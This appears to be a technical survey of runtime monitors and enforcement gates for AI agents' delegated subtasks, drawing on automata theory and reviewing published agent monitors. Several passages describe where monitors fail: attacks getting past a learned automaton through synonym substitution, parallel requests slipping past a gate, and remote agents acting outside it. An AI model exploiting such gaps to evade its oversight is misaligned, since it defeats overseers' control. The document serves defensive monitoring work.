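Computational linguists studied such approximations to process context-free grammars with finite automata. Nederhof, in *Regular Approximation of CFLs*, describes two ways to derive a finite automaton from a stack machine. Forbidding stacks above a fixed height gives an under-approximation. Treating different stacks as the same, for instance whenever their newest entries agree, gives an over-approximation, because after removing an entry the automaton must allow for every entry that could have been underneath.

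Mohri and Nederhof (2001), in *Regular Approximation of Context-Free Grammars through Transformation*, change the grammar instead. Suppose that a planning task always delegates one test-writing task, which delegates either one more planning task or nothing:

A → +P B -P
B → +T A -T
B → +T -T

The symbols A and B are placeholders for complete tasks. The method, which Eğecioğlu (2009), in *Strongly Regular Grammars and Regular Approximation of Context-Free Languages*, sets out step by step, adds a partner for each placeholder. A′ stands for whatever may follow a completed A. The method then cuts each rule after every placeholder:

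A → +P B and B′ → -P A′
B → +T A and A′ → -T B′
B → +T -T B′
A′ → (nothing) and B′ → (nothing)

Every new rule has at most one placeholder, at its end, so a finite automaton can follow the rules by storing the current placeholder and its position in a rule. The automaton still checks that the start events alternate between P and T, and that the end events alternate between T and P. It therefore rejects this log at event 6, where the outer T ends before the P inside it:

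+P +T +P +T -T -T -P -P

The automaton no longer compares the number of starts with the number of ends, so it accepts +P +T -T -P -T -P, which ends four tasks after starting only two.

How much the monitor can still check depends on how the grammar restricts the order of kinds. The grammar for all well-nested logs lets any kind delegate to any other. After the same transformation, it allows every sequence of the six events, so a monitor built from it would never raise an alarm.

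The new grammar adds at most one placeholder for each original one, so people can still read and edit it. Mohri and Nederhof also report that the resulting automata were small enough for applications such as speech recognition. More elaborate methods can need much more computing resources. One of them considers all stacks in which no symbol occurs twice, and Nederhof reports that two independent implementations of it crashed on a grammar of 57 rules for part of Java.

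Nederhof's refinements resemble the two designs for a small stack. Copying the rules for the outermost levels before applying the transformation keeps those levels exact, and another way of copying keeps the innermost levels exact. His example is the set of palindromes of even length. With three exact levels, the only strings of up to six letters that the automaton accepts are palindromes. In longer strings, it matches only the three outermost or the three innermost letters on each side, depending on the refinement. A finite automaton can't count the levels in between, so it has to allow for them ending at many points. The design that keeps the oldest entries avoids this guesswork by using a counter.

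A transformation can also produce a looser approximation than necessary. Eğecioğlu gives a grammar that generates no string of two to seven letters, although its approximation accepts every non-empty string. He then replaces only the parts of the grammar that cause the unlimited nesting. The result is still an over-approximation, but it excludes all strings of two to seven letters, as the original grammar does.

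### When the agent system guarantees nesting

Some rules are easier to check if the agent system makes every task wait for its subtasks to finish. The log is then always well-nested, and the monitor only has to check what the rule adds. In *Validating Streaming XML Documents*, Segoufin and Vianu studied which rules a finite automaton can check with and without the guarantee that an XML document is well-nested. Their rules specify which sequences of children each kind of element may have. For an agent, such a rule might be "a plan delegates any number of test-writing tasks, and each of those delegates at most one test run".

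If the agent system doesn't guarantee that starts and ends match, a finite automaton can check such a set of rules only if no kind can contain itself, directly or through other kinds, which limits the depth. With the guarantee, it can also check some rules that allow unlimited depth. For example, suppose a plan delegates one task of kind T, and each T may delegate at most one further T. The monitor then only has to check that no task starts after one has ended.

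Another example is the rule that plans delegate only test-writing tasks and test-writing tasks delegate only plans. The monitor can check this rule one pair of neighbouring events at a time. Only +T or -P may come right after +P or -T.

If the plan must delegate exactly two tasks of kind T, and each T still delegates at most one further T, the guarantee isn't enough. Segoufin and Sirangelo, in *Constant-memory validation of streaming XML documents against DTDs*, give this as an example of a simple rule that no finite automaton can check. An argument that Segoufin and Vianu use for similar rules shows why. When a monitor with *s* states reads the same event *s* times in a row, it ends up going round a cycle of at most *s* states. Another *s*! copies of the event bring it back to the same state. For three states, *s*! is 6, so the monitor can't distinguish these two logs:

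- +P, then 3 starts of T, 3 ends, 3 starts and 3 ends, then -P
- +P, then 9 starts of T, 3 ends, 3 starts and 9 ends, then -P

Both logs are well-nested. In the first, the plan delegates two chains of three tasks, as required. In the second, the plan delegates only one chain, and the sixth T in that chain delegates twice. A monitor that also tracks the depth can tell them apart, because a new T may follow the end of another only when nothing but the plan is open.

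The log format can supply the missing information instead. If tasks in the first chain are labeled T1 and those in the second T2, a finite automaton can check that all starts of T1 come first, then all ends of T1, then the starts and ends of T2. Segoufin and Vianu prove that suitable labels exist for every set of rules of this form. The labels record how far the parent has got through its permitted sequence of subtasks, so the agent system has to track this and write it into the log.

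For rules without such labels, Segoufin and Vianu found conditions that every checkable set of rules must meet. One is that if a subtask can contain another task of its parent's kind, what came before the subtask can't affect what may follow it. For example, suppose T may delegate "a T, then a test run" or "a review, then a T", but not "a review, a T, then a test run". By the time the inner T ends, a finite automaton may no longer store whether the review took place.

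Some checkable rules require the monitor to count in a cycle. Segoufin and Vianu give an example in which the monitor tracks whether the number of certain pairs of neighbouring events is odd or even. Segoufin and Sirangelo generalise this to finite groups, which are fixed sets of values that a monitor can combine and undo, like hours on a clock. Each pair of successive subtasks contributes a value, chosen so that the total distinguishes permitted sequences from certain forbidden ones. An algorithm can decide whether a given rule has a suitable group in which the order of combination doesn't matter. Segoufin and Sirangelo conjecture, but do not prove, that finite groups cover all checkable rules.

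A monitor that relies on the guarantee that logs are well nested can give any verdict on a log that isn't, so testing it on such logs may not show whether it is correct. Segoufin and Vianu describe two five-state automata that agree on all well-nested documents but disagree on others, and neither can be made smaller. So, unlike in the Myhill–Nerode theorem, there isn't always a single smallest monitor.

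### Storing depths instead of tasks

If a log is guaranteed to be properly nested, a monitor can often use a few numbers instead of a stack. *Stackless Processing of Streamed Trees* (Barloy, Murlak and Paperman, 2021) studies depth-register automata, which have finitely many states, a counter for the current depth and a fixed number of registers. The automaton can store the current depth in a register and later test whether the depth is less than, equal to or greater than the stored value.

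A monitor can check the rule "no write anywhere inside a read-only subtask" with one register. When a read-only subtask starts and the register is empty, the monitor stores the current depth. Any write while the register holds a value is a violation. When the depth drops below the stored value, the read-only subtask has ended, and the monitor empties the register.

| Event | Depth afterwards | Register | Verdict |
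| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +P | 1 | empty | undecided |
| +T, read-only | 2 | 2 | undecided |
| +R, read-only | 3 | 2 | undecided |
| -R | 2 | 2 | undecided |
| -T | 1 | empty | undecided |
| write | 1 | empty | undecided |
| +T, read-only | 2 | 2 | undecided |
| write | 2 | 2 | violated |

The monitor doesn't need a second register for R, because everything inside R is also inside T. For depths up to a million, the depth and the register together take 40 bits. The monitor relies on the guarantee here because, after a premature end, it can no longer tell from the depth which tasks are open.

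A small change makes the rule much harder to check. Suppose a read-only task may not delegate a deployment directly, but its subtasks may. Whenever a subtask ends, the monitor needs a record of whether the parent task is read-only. The number of possible chains of open tasks, each read-only or not, doubles with every level. By the earlier argument about counters, once the chains are long enough, two different chains of the same length must leave the monitor in the same configuration.

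The same end events lead both logs back to the deepest level at which those two chains differ. If the task at that level then delegates a deployment, only one of the logs contains a violation, but the monitor gives the same verdict on both. Barloy and colleagues prove that no fixed number of registers is enough, even if the monitor gives its verdict only at the end of the log. If each start event recorded whether the parent was read-only, the monitor could check the rule from that event alone.

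Barloy and colleagues compare four patterns that differ only in how a task relates to those around it. For an agent, the monitor would have to flag the following test runs when they start:

| Test runs to flag | Memory needed if the log is well-nested |
| --- | --- |
| all, if the outermost task is a plan | finitely many states |
| those that the outermost task delegates directly, if it is a plan | depth and registers |
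| those anywhere inside a plan | depth and registers |
| those that any plan delegates directly | more than any fixed number of registers |

The difference comes from what the monitor must restore when a task ends. If the current state and the kind of task that ended determine the state before the task started, the monitor can calculate that earlier state and needs no registers. Otherwise, it can use a register for each change of state that happens at most once as tasks nest deeper. The last row requires it to restore states that alternate without limit. For rules about the chain of tasks from the outermost one down, Barloy and colleagues give an exact criterion that an algorithm can test in polynomial time.

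Similar rules about neighbouring subtasks can need different amounts of memory. A finite automaton can check whether some task delegated a test run and then immediately a review, because the end of the test run and the start of the review are adjacent events in the log. For three subtasks in a row, such as an edit, a test run and a review, even depth registers aren't enough. But a single depth register can check that all deployments happen at the same depth, which no visibly pushdown automaton can do.

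A monitor with a full stack can check the rules about direct delegation and about three subtasks in a row, and it can avoid late answers. *Earliest query answering over streamed trees* (2026) presents an algorithm designed to give each answer as soon as the rest of the document can no longer change it. The algorithm does constant work per update and uses a stack whose size is proportional to the document's depth.

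### Finding out whether a stack is necessary

A developer would want to know whether a finite-state monitor could check the rule exactly before settling for an approximation. Nederhof cites an algorithm by Stearns (1967) that decides this for deterministic pushdown automata and, if the answer is yes, leads to an equivalent finite automaton. The question is also decidable for visibly pushdown automata, because each one has a deterministic equivalent. However, the number of states in the finite automaton can be doubly exponential in the size of the pushdown automaton.

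No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a regular set. Even when the set is regular, no computable function of the grammar's size bounds the number of states a monitor needs. But a developer can test a sufficient condition from Chomsky. A grammar generates a regular set if no placeholder can produce a sequence containing that same placeholder with something on both sides.

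Eğecioğlu turns this condition into a test on a graph, for grammars whose rules replace a placeholder with two placeholders or with a single event. Each rule A → B C adds an arrow from A to B in one colour and an arrow from A to C in another. If all placeholders can produce one another, the grammar meets the condition exactly when every cycle in the graph has a single colour.

Failing the test proves nothing. The following grammar generates all sequences of *a* and *b* with an even length, which a monitor with two states can recognise:

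S → a S a | a S b | b S a | b S b | (nothing)

It fails the test because S occurs between two letters. Nederhof's transformation then produces an automaton that also accepts sequences of odd length.

Guaranteeing that a log is well nested makes the monitor's work easier, but it makes it harder to decide whether a finite automaton can check a given rule. Barloy and colleagues describe this as an open problem for arbitrary rules that a stack monitor can check. Segoufin and Vianu solved it for rules about permitted sequences of subtasks, in the case where all the kinds of subtask that can lead to unlimited nesting can also occur inside one another.

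### Experience from intrusion detection

The closest measurements of what a monitor misses without a stack come from intrusion detection, where a monitor compares a running program's system calls, such as the call to open a file, with a model of what the program's code can do. If two places in the program call the same function, a finite-state model typically doesn't store which one made the call, so it accepts a run in which the function returns to the wrong caller. An attacker who has taken control of the program can use such a run without raising an alarm. A stack model stores the caller, so it rejects the run.

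Wagner and Dean (2001) built both types of model for the same programs, including the mail server sendmail. They measured precision by the average number of different system calls a model would accept next, since a smaller number leaves an attacker fewer options. The stack model was more precise but too slow for practical use on some programs. The monitor received only system calls, not function calls or returns, so it had to consider every stack consistent with those calls.

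Giffin, Jha and Miller (2004) removed most of this guesswork by making the programs send extra events at function calls and returns. They reported that their stack model was about ten times as precise as a finite-state model and took about as long once they limited the extra events. Delegation logs already contain the corresponding start and end events, so a stack monitor for an agent avoids the slowdown that Wagner and Dean encountered. The gain in precision is harder to transfer to agents, because it depends on how often a program calls the same function from different places.

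## Can a monitor prevent a violation, or only report it?

A monitor that reads a log receives each event after it has happened. If -T arrives while R is still open, T has already returned its result to P, and the monitor can only raise an alarm. A monitor can prevent the violation only if it is a gate, which receives each event as a request and holds it until it has checked the rule. Cassar (2018), in *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, calls this enforcement and distinguishes it from runtime verification, which only gives verdicts, and from runtime adaptation, which may let a violation happen and then limits the damage.

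### Holding a parent's end event

For the parent-child property, the gate only has to control when tasks end. When a task requests to end, the gate checks whether any task it delegated is still open. If so, it holds the end event until the last of these subtasks has ended. On the faulty log, this gives:

| Request | Gate's action | Released log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +P | release | +P |
| +T | release | +P +T |
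| +R | release | +P +T +R |
| -T | hold, because R is open | +P +T +R |
| -R | release -R, then -T | +P +T +R -R -T |
| -P | release | +P +T +R -R -T -P |

The released log is the correct example log. To produce it, the gate needs the table of open tasks and their parents, plus one bit per entry that records whether the task's end is waiting. Codex's default limit of six threads, plus the main session, gives seven entries, so this adds seven bits to a table of 224 bytes.

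Cassar cites earlier work that requires an enforcement monitor to be at least sound and transparent. Soundness means that what the monitor releases always satisfies the rule, and transparency means that it doesn't change runs that were already correct. This gate meets both requirements because it holds an end event only when releasing it would violate the rule.

Putting the events in the right order doesn't always repair the work. If T wrote its result before the test run finished, delaying T's end won't add the test result to it. It can be better to reject T's request to end and let T continue, as a Claude Code hook can do when a subagent is about to stop. If R never ends, the gate makes T wait forever.

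### Stopping the whole run

A cruder gate stops the agent before the forbidden event. On the faulty log, it releases +P +T +R and then ends the run. The released log contains no violation, but all three tasks are unfinished.

Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has no information about future events, and the run may end at any time. If the monitor allowed a forbidden beginning because later events might make up for it, the run could end before those events occurred. The monitor therefore has to stop the run at every forbidden beginning, which also rules out all its continuations. It must also reject every forbidden run after finitely many events. These two requirements define a safety property.

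A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces any weaker rule that follows from it, although it may stop some runs that the weaker rule allows. If several monitors watch the same run, together they enforce all their rules.

Schneider's monitors can have infinitely many states, which they need for rules such as one requiring a variable to always equal the sum of its earlier values. He still expected finite storage to be enough in practice, because mechanisms in use at the time enforced real security policies with modest storage. Whether finite storage is enough for delegated tasks depends on whether something limits their depth or number.

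### Suppressing and inserting events

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker gave monitors more ways to intervene. Their *Edit Automata* can stop the run, suppress an event without stopping the run, or insert an event that the program didn't produce. Holding -T combines the last two, since the gate suppresses -T at first and inserts it after -R. The gate can also cancel R when T requests to end, insert an -R marked as cancelled, and then release -T.

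Edit automata can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose an agent must apply all the file changes in a batch or none of them. A log with half a batch breaks this rule, but the remaining changes would make it correct, so the rule is not a safety property. An edit automaton can suppress the changes until the batch is complete and then insert them all, so the files stay unchanged if the agent stops halfway.

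This works if the agent can continue before its changes take effect, for example by editing a separate copy of the files. It doesn't work for delegation, because R could never run if a gate withheld +R until R had finished. The buffer also needs enough memory to hold the largest batch, whereas the gate for the parent-child property holds at most one end event per open task.

### Gates with limited memory

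A gate with too little memory releases events it should block or blocks events it should release, depending on what it stores.

In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) studied monitors that store only which events have occurred, not their order or how many times each occurred. Such a monitor needs *m* bits for *m* possible events, and it can enforce several established security policies. One is the "Chinese Wall" policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's data may not see a competitor's. Another policy, which could also apply to an AI agent, sorts programs by their behaviour. Once a program has opened a network connection, it counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files.

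The set of past events is not enough for nested tasks because, like one counter per kind, it doesn't show the order in which the open tasks started. It also doesn't record repeated events. If T starts a second test run after the first has finished, the set doesn't change, so the gate can't determine whether a test run is still open.

Fong also studied a version that can delete events from the set. A gate could then remove +R when R ends and store only the kinds of task that are open. This solves the problem with successive test runs, but the set still doesn't record the order of open tasks or how many of each kind are open.

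A stack and a set can each enforce some policies that the other can't. Fong compares these monitors with stack inspection, a method in Java's runtime environment that grants permissions according to which calls are currently open. A stack can enforce "no upload inside a task that handles confidential data", but the set can't, because it doesn't show whether such a task is still open. Stack inspection discards the record of a task when the task ends, so only the set can enforce "no upload after any task has handled confidential data".

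The result depends on what the events contain. As Fong points out, if every event included its position in the log, the set of events would determine their order, and a monitor that stored the set could enforce any safety property. But the monitor would then be storing the whole log.

Tawbi, Debbabi and Talhi (2008), in *Execution monitoring enforcement under memory-limitation constraints*, model limited memory with bounded-history automata. One simple way to bound the history is to keep only the most recent events. A gate that stores the last event can already block -T in the faulty log, because +R came immediately before it. But a gate that stores the last 100 events fails on these two logs, where the part in brackets occurs 50 times:

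+P +T (+R -R) … (+R -R) -P
+P (+R -R) … (+R -R) -P

When the gate receives -P, the last 100 events are the same in both logs. Only the log with +T contains a violation, because T is still open when P ends. The 41-state monitor for a depth of three distinguishes the two logs with six bits, while storing 100 events of six types takes 259 bits. Storing recent events is therefore a poor choice, even when there is plenty of memory.

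Beauquier, Cohen and Lanotte compared finite-state edit automata with edit automata that also have a stack. With a stack, the gate can enforce the parent-child property at any depth in a sequential log by cancelling subtasks. If -T arrives while R is on top, the gate removes R, inserts a cancelled -R, then removes T and releases -T. Holding -T instead is harder with a stack than with a table, because the gate would have to mark T as waiting, and T's entry is below R's.

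A gate with finitely many states can't store an unlimited number of open tasks, but it can block new tasks from starting. If it has room for three entries, it can block every start event that would open a fourth task. It then always has a complete list of the open tasks, so it can block every premature end, however long the run. A monitor that only reports can't limit the number of open tasks in this way. However, the gate is not transparent, because it also blocks deeper delegations that would have been correct. The depth limits of Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw have this effect, although their documentation gives other reasons for them, such as cost.

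### Will every subtask finish?

"Every delegated subtask eventually finishes" is a natural property to check alongside the parent-child property, but a monitor can't refute it from a finite log, because the open subtasks could still finish. It also can't confirm the property while the agent may continue, because the agent could start another subtask that never finishes. Aceto and colleagues use the same argument for the rule that a system performs only finitely many recoveries.

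They sort properties by how much a monitor can guarantee without ever being wrong. Applied to rules for agents, their levels look like this:

| Rule | Verdict that a monitor can still give | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No task ends before a task it delegated | *violated*, for every violation | partially monitorable |
| Task 7 ends | *satisfied*, whenever it does | partially monitorable |
| No deployment happens, and a test run eventually passes | *violated*, if there is a deployment | persistently informative |
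| The log starts with an approval, or every subtask eventually finishes | *satisfied*, if it starts with an approval | informative |
| Every subtask eventually finishes | none | sound only |

A property is "persistently informative" if, at every point in the log, some continuation leads to a verdict. An "informative" property only has to meet this condition at the start of the log. For example, the monitor for the fourth rule will never give a verdict if the log doesn't start with an approval. Chen and colleagues propose deleting a monitor as soon as it can no longer reach a verdict, which frees its memory.

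The second and last rows show that a monitor can confirm that a given task has ended, but not that all tasks have, because more can always start. Chen and colleagues point out that for a rule like the one in the second row, any code a developer writes to handle a violation will never run.

If the agent system writes a closing event when the run is over, the rule becomes "the run doesn't close while a task is open", which is a safety property. If every end event belongs to an open task, the monitor only needs to count open tasks. On the log +P +T +R followed by the closing event, the count is three, so the verdict is *violated*. But a system that crashes may never write the closing event. Claude Code's `Stop` event doesn't mark the end of the run, since background tasks may still be running when it fires.

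### Deadlines

A deadline also makes the rule a safety property. If every subtask must finish within 30 minutes, a monitor can report a violation as soon as a subtask has been open longer than that. The monitor needs a clock and the start time of each open subtask. If times are stored in whole seconds, 11 bits per subtask are enough, because the monitor only has to distinguish ages up to 1,800 seconds. For the 3,906 sessions that OpenClaw's default limits allow, that adds about 5 kilobytes to the table.

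The monitor needs less memory if every task has the same deadline and a gate already enforces the parent-child property. An inner task then starts later and ends earlier than the task around it, so if the outermost task meets its deadline, all the tasks inside it do too. The monitor therefore only has to time the outermost tasks.

Enforcing a deadline is harder than detecting that a task missed it. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it by stopping the run, because time keeps passing after the run stops. If the rule instead limits the wait to a number of execution steps, the monitor can stop the run before the limit is exceeded.

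A gate that can insert events can also cancel a task shortly before the deadline and insert its end event, provided that the agent system can reliably stop the task. Codex does something similar when it stops workers for table rows after 1,800 seconds. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a cancelled task counts as finished, because if it doesn't, the gate has met the deadline without achieving the rule's purpose.

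### Attempts and effects

The theory assumes that the monitor receives the right events and that its decisions take effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes what an agent system needs to meet these assumptions. Ferrando's Python package, AgenticRV, connects monitors to LangGraph, a framework for agent workflows, and to two protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting them to other agents. AgenticRV can hold requests for some operations until the monitors return their verdicts, but it can only observe other operations.

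AgenticRV can give each monitor its own selection of the data. This selection is enough to check a rule if any two logs that look the same to the monitor also require the same answer. It is not enough for the example logs without labels on their end events, because they look identical but only one is correct.

Ferrando tested the condition with a rule that an agent may send a report on an incident only after someone has approved that incident. Seven short scenarios contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe. With all the necessary data, the monitors blocked exactly those six. Without the incident identifiers, they released a report on one incident because of an approval for another. When the monitor that checked approvals received only events from the tool protocol, which did not include the approvals, both legitimate reports were blocked.

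Leaving out events can also change what a rule means. In another experiment, a repair needed an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. If someone filters out diagnostic events to save work, fewer steps separate the approval from the repair, and an old approval may count as recent.

That experiment also combined two monitors, one for the order of events and one for the content and destination of reports. Of 34 requests, six were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of the six through, but together they blocked all six. Neither blocked a safe request. These were constructed cases with one request at a time, so they show that the connection works but not how it would perform with real agents. The delay was small, but it was measured with monitors that answered immediately without checking anything. A protected tool call took 0.30 milliseconds without monitors,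 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight.

Ferrando also distinguishes between an attempt and a completed effect. Suppose a gate uses the 41-state monitor and blocks -T while R is open. The monitor is then in the *violated* state, which it can never leave, so the gate would block every later request, even the correct -R. This is reasonable only if the gate is meant to stop the run at the first attempted violation.

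Otherwise, the gate has to stay in the state "P, T, R", because the blocked event had no effect. It can then allow -R, and accept -T when T tries again. A separate monitor can record the failed attempt for later review. Resetting the gate after every blocked request would be wrong, because it would also erase the list of open tasks.

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every sequence of completed effects within a safety property under four conditions:

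1. Every effect passes through a point where the gate can hold it.
2. Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate always checks a request against what has actually happened.
3. The gate must answer before the effect, and it rejects every request that would break the rule.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the gate, reliably blocks the effect.

The proof is by induction. The empty sequence satisfies the rule. A blocked request doesn't change the sequence, and the gate releases a request only if the sequence would still satisfy the rule with that request added. A system that lets requests through when the monitor times out breaks the fourth condition.

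### Remote agents and parallel actions

Condition 1 often fails for remote agents. AgenticRV can hold an outgoing message or task request, but not actions another agent takes on its own machine. If T runs remotely and delegates R there, neither end event passes through the local gate, so the gate can't prevent T from ending too early. Condition 4 can also fail if the gate tries to cancel a remote task, because releasing the cancellation request doesn't guarantee that the other agent stops.

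The parent-child property is easier to enforce if only the child is remote, because the gate must control when the parent ends but only needs a reliable report that the child has finished. If R runs remotely and T locally, the gate can hold -T until that report arrives. A lost report would leave T waiting forever, and a false one could let T end before R.

Parallel actions can break condition 2. Suppose T makes two requests at almost the same time, one to start subtask R and one to end T. The gate finds that T has no open subtasks and approves the end. Before the end takes effect, the gate checks the other request, finds that T is still open and approves the start of R. Each decision was correct when the gate made it, but together they can produce the log +P +T +R -T.

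Ferrando notes that concurrent operations need either an uninterrupted check and release or a separate argument for the rule being checked. The parent-child property has such an argument, because a conflict can arise only between the end of a task and the start or end of its own subtasks. The gate can therefore lock a task's entry while it checks that task's end, and refuse new subtasks once it has approved or held the end. Unrelated branches can continue in parallel. The bit that marks a waiting end can also mark an approved one, so the table doesn't have to grow.

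### Structured concurrency

Some programming languages and libraries build the parent-child property into the way programs start parallel tasks, an approach called structured concurrency. In Trio, a Python library, a task starts its children inside a block called a nursery, and the program can't leave the block until all of them have finished. Kotlin's `coroutineScope` and Java's `StructuredTaskScope` also wait for the tasks started inside them.

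If P starts T in such a block, and T starts R in a block of its own, T can't end before R. A monitor for the parent-child property would never find a violation. The runtime now needs the memory instead, because it has to track the unfinished children of every open block.

The guarantee applies to the task that owns the block, which isn't always the one that started the work. In Trio, task P can pass its nursery to task T, which can then start task R in it. R may outlast T but not P. Kotlin lets programmers start tasks in a global scope, where no parent waits for them.

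Structured concurrency doesn't guarantee that tasks finish. If a child in a Trio nursery fails, Trio cancels its siblings but still waits for them to stop. A child that never responds to the cancellation keeps its parent open forever. A timeout on the block also cancels and then waits, so it can't enforce a deadline on such a child.

The guarantee also doesn't extend beyond the runtime. If R is an agent on another machine, the local program has only a task that waits for R's reply. When the program cancels that task, the block can close while R keeps working. To prevent this, the local task has to forward the cancellation and stay open until the remote system confirms that R has stopped.

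## What do existing monitors for AI agents remember, and how well do they work?

Published monitors for AI agents range from those that keep only the next tool call to those that keep every event in a run. The faulty log provides a simple test for them. Event 4 is a request to end T while R is open, and a monitor can catch this only if its memory or the event itself shows that R is open.

The monitor must also receive R's start and end as separate events. Some of the systems below record a tool call and its result as a single event. If T starts R through such a call and waits for the result, R appears as one event and T can't end before R does. From here on, we assume separate start and end events.

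### Rules about the next call

AgentSpec is a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, conditions and a response. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec rules as checks on the pending call, although some also use earlier events. A rule that reads only the pending call fails the test, because -T is correct in one example log and a violation in the other.

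If the agent system adds the number of open subtasks to every request to end, the rule "Reject the request if the number is above zero" works at any depth, but the agent system has to store the count. A developer can also write code that stores the necessary history inside the rule engine. Kekatos and colleagues object that every application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

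### Automata with and without variables

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) learns a finite automaton from the logs of harmless runs. The automaton specifies which tool calls may follow one another and what values their parameters may take. Checking a call takes one table lookup and adds 2.2 milliseconds. On the Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded 5.6 percent of the time on average, and 2.2 percent of the time in the three scenarios with structured workflows. In those three scenarios, attacks succeeded 12.8 percent of the time against Aegis, a scanner that stores no history. The automaton also made 2.0 percent of harmless tasks fail.

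Dang identifies loosely checked parameters as the weak point. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms got past the monitor 18 percent of the time, so sensitive parameters need exact lists of allowed values.

Like any finite automaton, this one can check the parent-child property only up to a fixed depth, which also depends on the runs it learned from. If none of those runs had four levels of delegation, the monitor may block a correct fourth level.

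*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a policy engine from Google, adds variables to the automaton. A language model writes a policy for each user request before the agent starts work. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls that can store values from one call and compare them with values in later calls. For example, it can require that a refund go to a sender in the list of transactions the agent has just read.

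In simplified notation, a policy for three levels of delegation could be

start x · (start y · (start z · end z)* · end y)* · end x

Here "start x" stores the new task in the variable x, and "end x" permits only the end of that task. On the faulty log, x, y and z hold P, T and R after event 3. The policy then permits only the end of R, so Sapien would deny -T. Without variables, an expression that allows any of the three kinds at every level would need 39 start events, one for each possible list of one to three open tasks. With variables it needs only three, but each further level needs another variable and another pair of brackets.

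Sapien's policies can also contain holes. For a request such as "complete the items on my to-do list", the policy leaves a hole for the items, and Sapien generates the missing part after the agent reads the list. If a generated part can itself contain a hole, a policy could grow by one level each time a task delegates. This would remove the depth limit, but the policy would need as much memory as a stack.

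The policy language also has an operator for subtasks that may interleave in any order. Ten independent subtasks of two steps each have 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations of progress, so 16 bits are enough to record the current one.

Tiffany and colleagues report that agents under Sapien complete nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones. They also checked whether each policy permits any sequence of calls that would carry out a given attack, assuming the attacker fully controls the agent. The policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read planted instructions, and 62 to 85 percent in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. However, a vague request leads to a broad policy, and Sapien can't make an agent finish its work.

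### Keeping the whole log

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) extends temporal logic with variables for values in the log, such as file names or task identifiers. It uses the same rules to score finished runs, block calls during a run and train models. With task identifiers, the parent-child property becomes "for every task *y* that *x* delegates, *x* does not end until *y* has ended". If the rule doesn't also require *y* to end, a monitor can detect any violation as soon as *x* ends before *y*. Some rules, such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation", can't be refuted partway through a run, so AgentLTL checks them when the run is over.

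Blocking a call doesn't always help the agent. In tests on seven models, Elkoussy and Perez blocked each forbidden call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. Compliance improved for five models and fell slightly for two strong ones. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings tested for four models, because it gave them no chance to recover.

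Agent-C also keeps the list of all calls so far. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, translate the rules and the log into one logical formula. A solver then checks whether any continuation of the log can satisfy it. Two rules are enough for the parent-child property:

After(start(task=a, parent=p), True, end(task=b, parent=q), a==b ∧ p==q)
¬Seq(end(task=a, parent=p), True, end(task=b, parent=q), q==a)

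The first rule requires every started task to end later, and the second forbids a task from ending after its parent. Once T has ended in the faulty log, the first rule still requires R to end, but the second forbids it. No continuation satisfies both rules, so Agent-C would block -T at event 4. Together, the rules are stricter than the parent-child property because they also forbid the run from finishing while any task is open.

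Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds a permitted continuation, so a solver timeout can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. The solver's formula grows with every call, whereas a table of open tasks shrinks when a task ends.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer service tasks, with rules such as "identify the user before opening an order". Agents based on three open models followed the rules in 38 percent of runs without a monitor, 82 percent with AgentSpec and 100 percent with Agent-C. A monitor that blocks every call its rules forbid should achieve full compliance, so the 100 percent result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

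The share of completed tasks is more informative. With the largest open model, Agent-C raised it from 26 to 53 percent on the retail tasks, while AgentSpec reached 37 percent. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec reached 39 percent and Agent-C 36 percent. Harmless tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a monitor.

### Keeping only what the formula needs

MonPoly, a general tool for runtime verification, checks metric first-order temporal logic, which combines variables with time limits. Its formulas describe violations. For the parent-child property, the formula is

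end(x) AND ((NOT end(y)) SINCE delegate(x, y))

It holds when *x* ends and some *y* has not ended since *x* delegated it. To evaluate "since", the monitor must store every pair (*x*, *y*) where *y* is still open. These pairs are the table of open tasks, so the monitor needs no depth limit.

The formula depends on identifiers. If the log contains only the kinds P, T and R, each variable has only three possible values. Leaving aside MonPoly's counting operators, one can then rewrite the formula in ordinary temporal logic, which can't express unlimited nesting.

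### Dependency graphs

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which stores a graph of everything that has happened in a run. Elkoussy and Perez cite FORGE under the name PCAS. In the graph, an arrow runs from each event to every later event it may have influenced. Policies consist of rules in Datalog, a database query language that allows recursion. A policy can, for example, block an email if chains of arrows lead to it from both a secret file and an untrusted document.

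Two rules express the parent-child property at any depth:

HasOpenSubtask(x) :- Delegated(x, y), not Ended(y).
Deny(a) :- EndRequest(a, x), HasOpenSubtask(x).

The symbol ":-" means "if". Under the first rule, *x* has an open subtask if it delegated some *y* that hasn't ended. The second rule denies *x*'s request to end if it has an open subtask.

A gate that only delays T's end can't ensure that T has taken R's result into account. FORGE's graph also permits a stronger rule, which requires an arrow from R's result to T's request to end. The arrow shows that the result was in T's context, but it doesn't show that T used the result, because FORGE draws an arrow from every message the model received.

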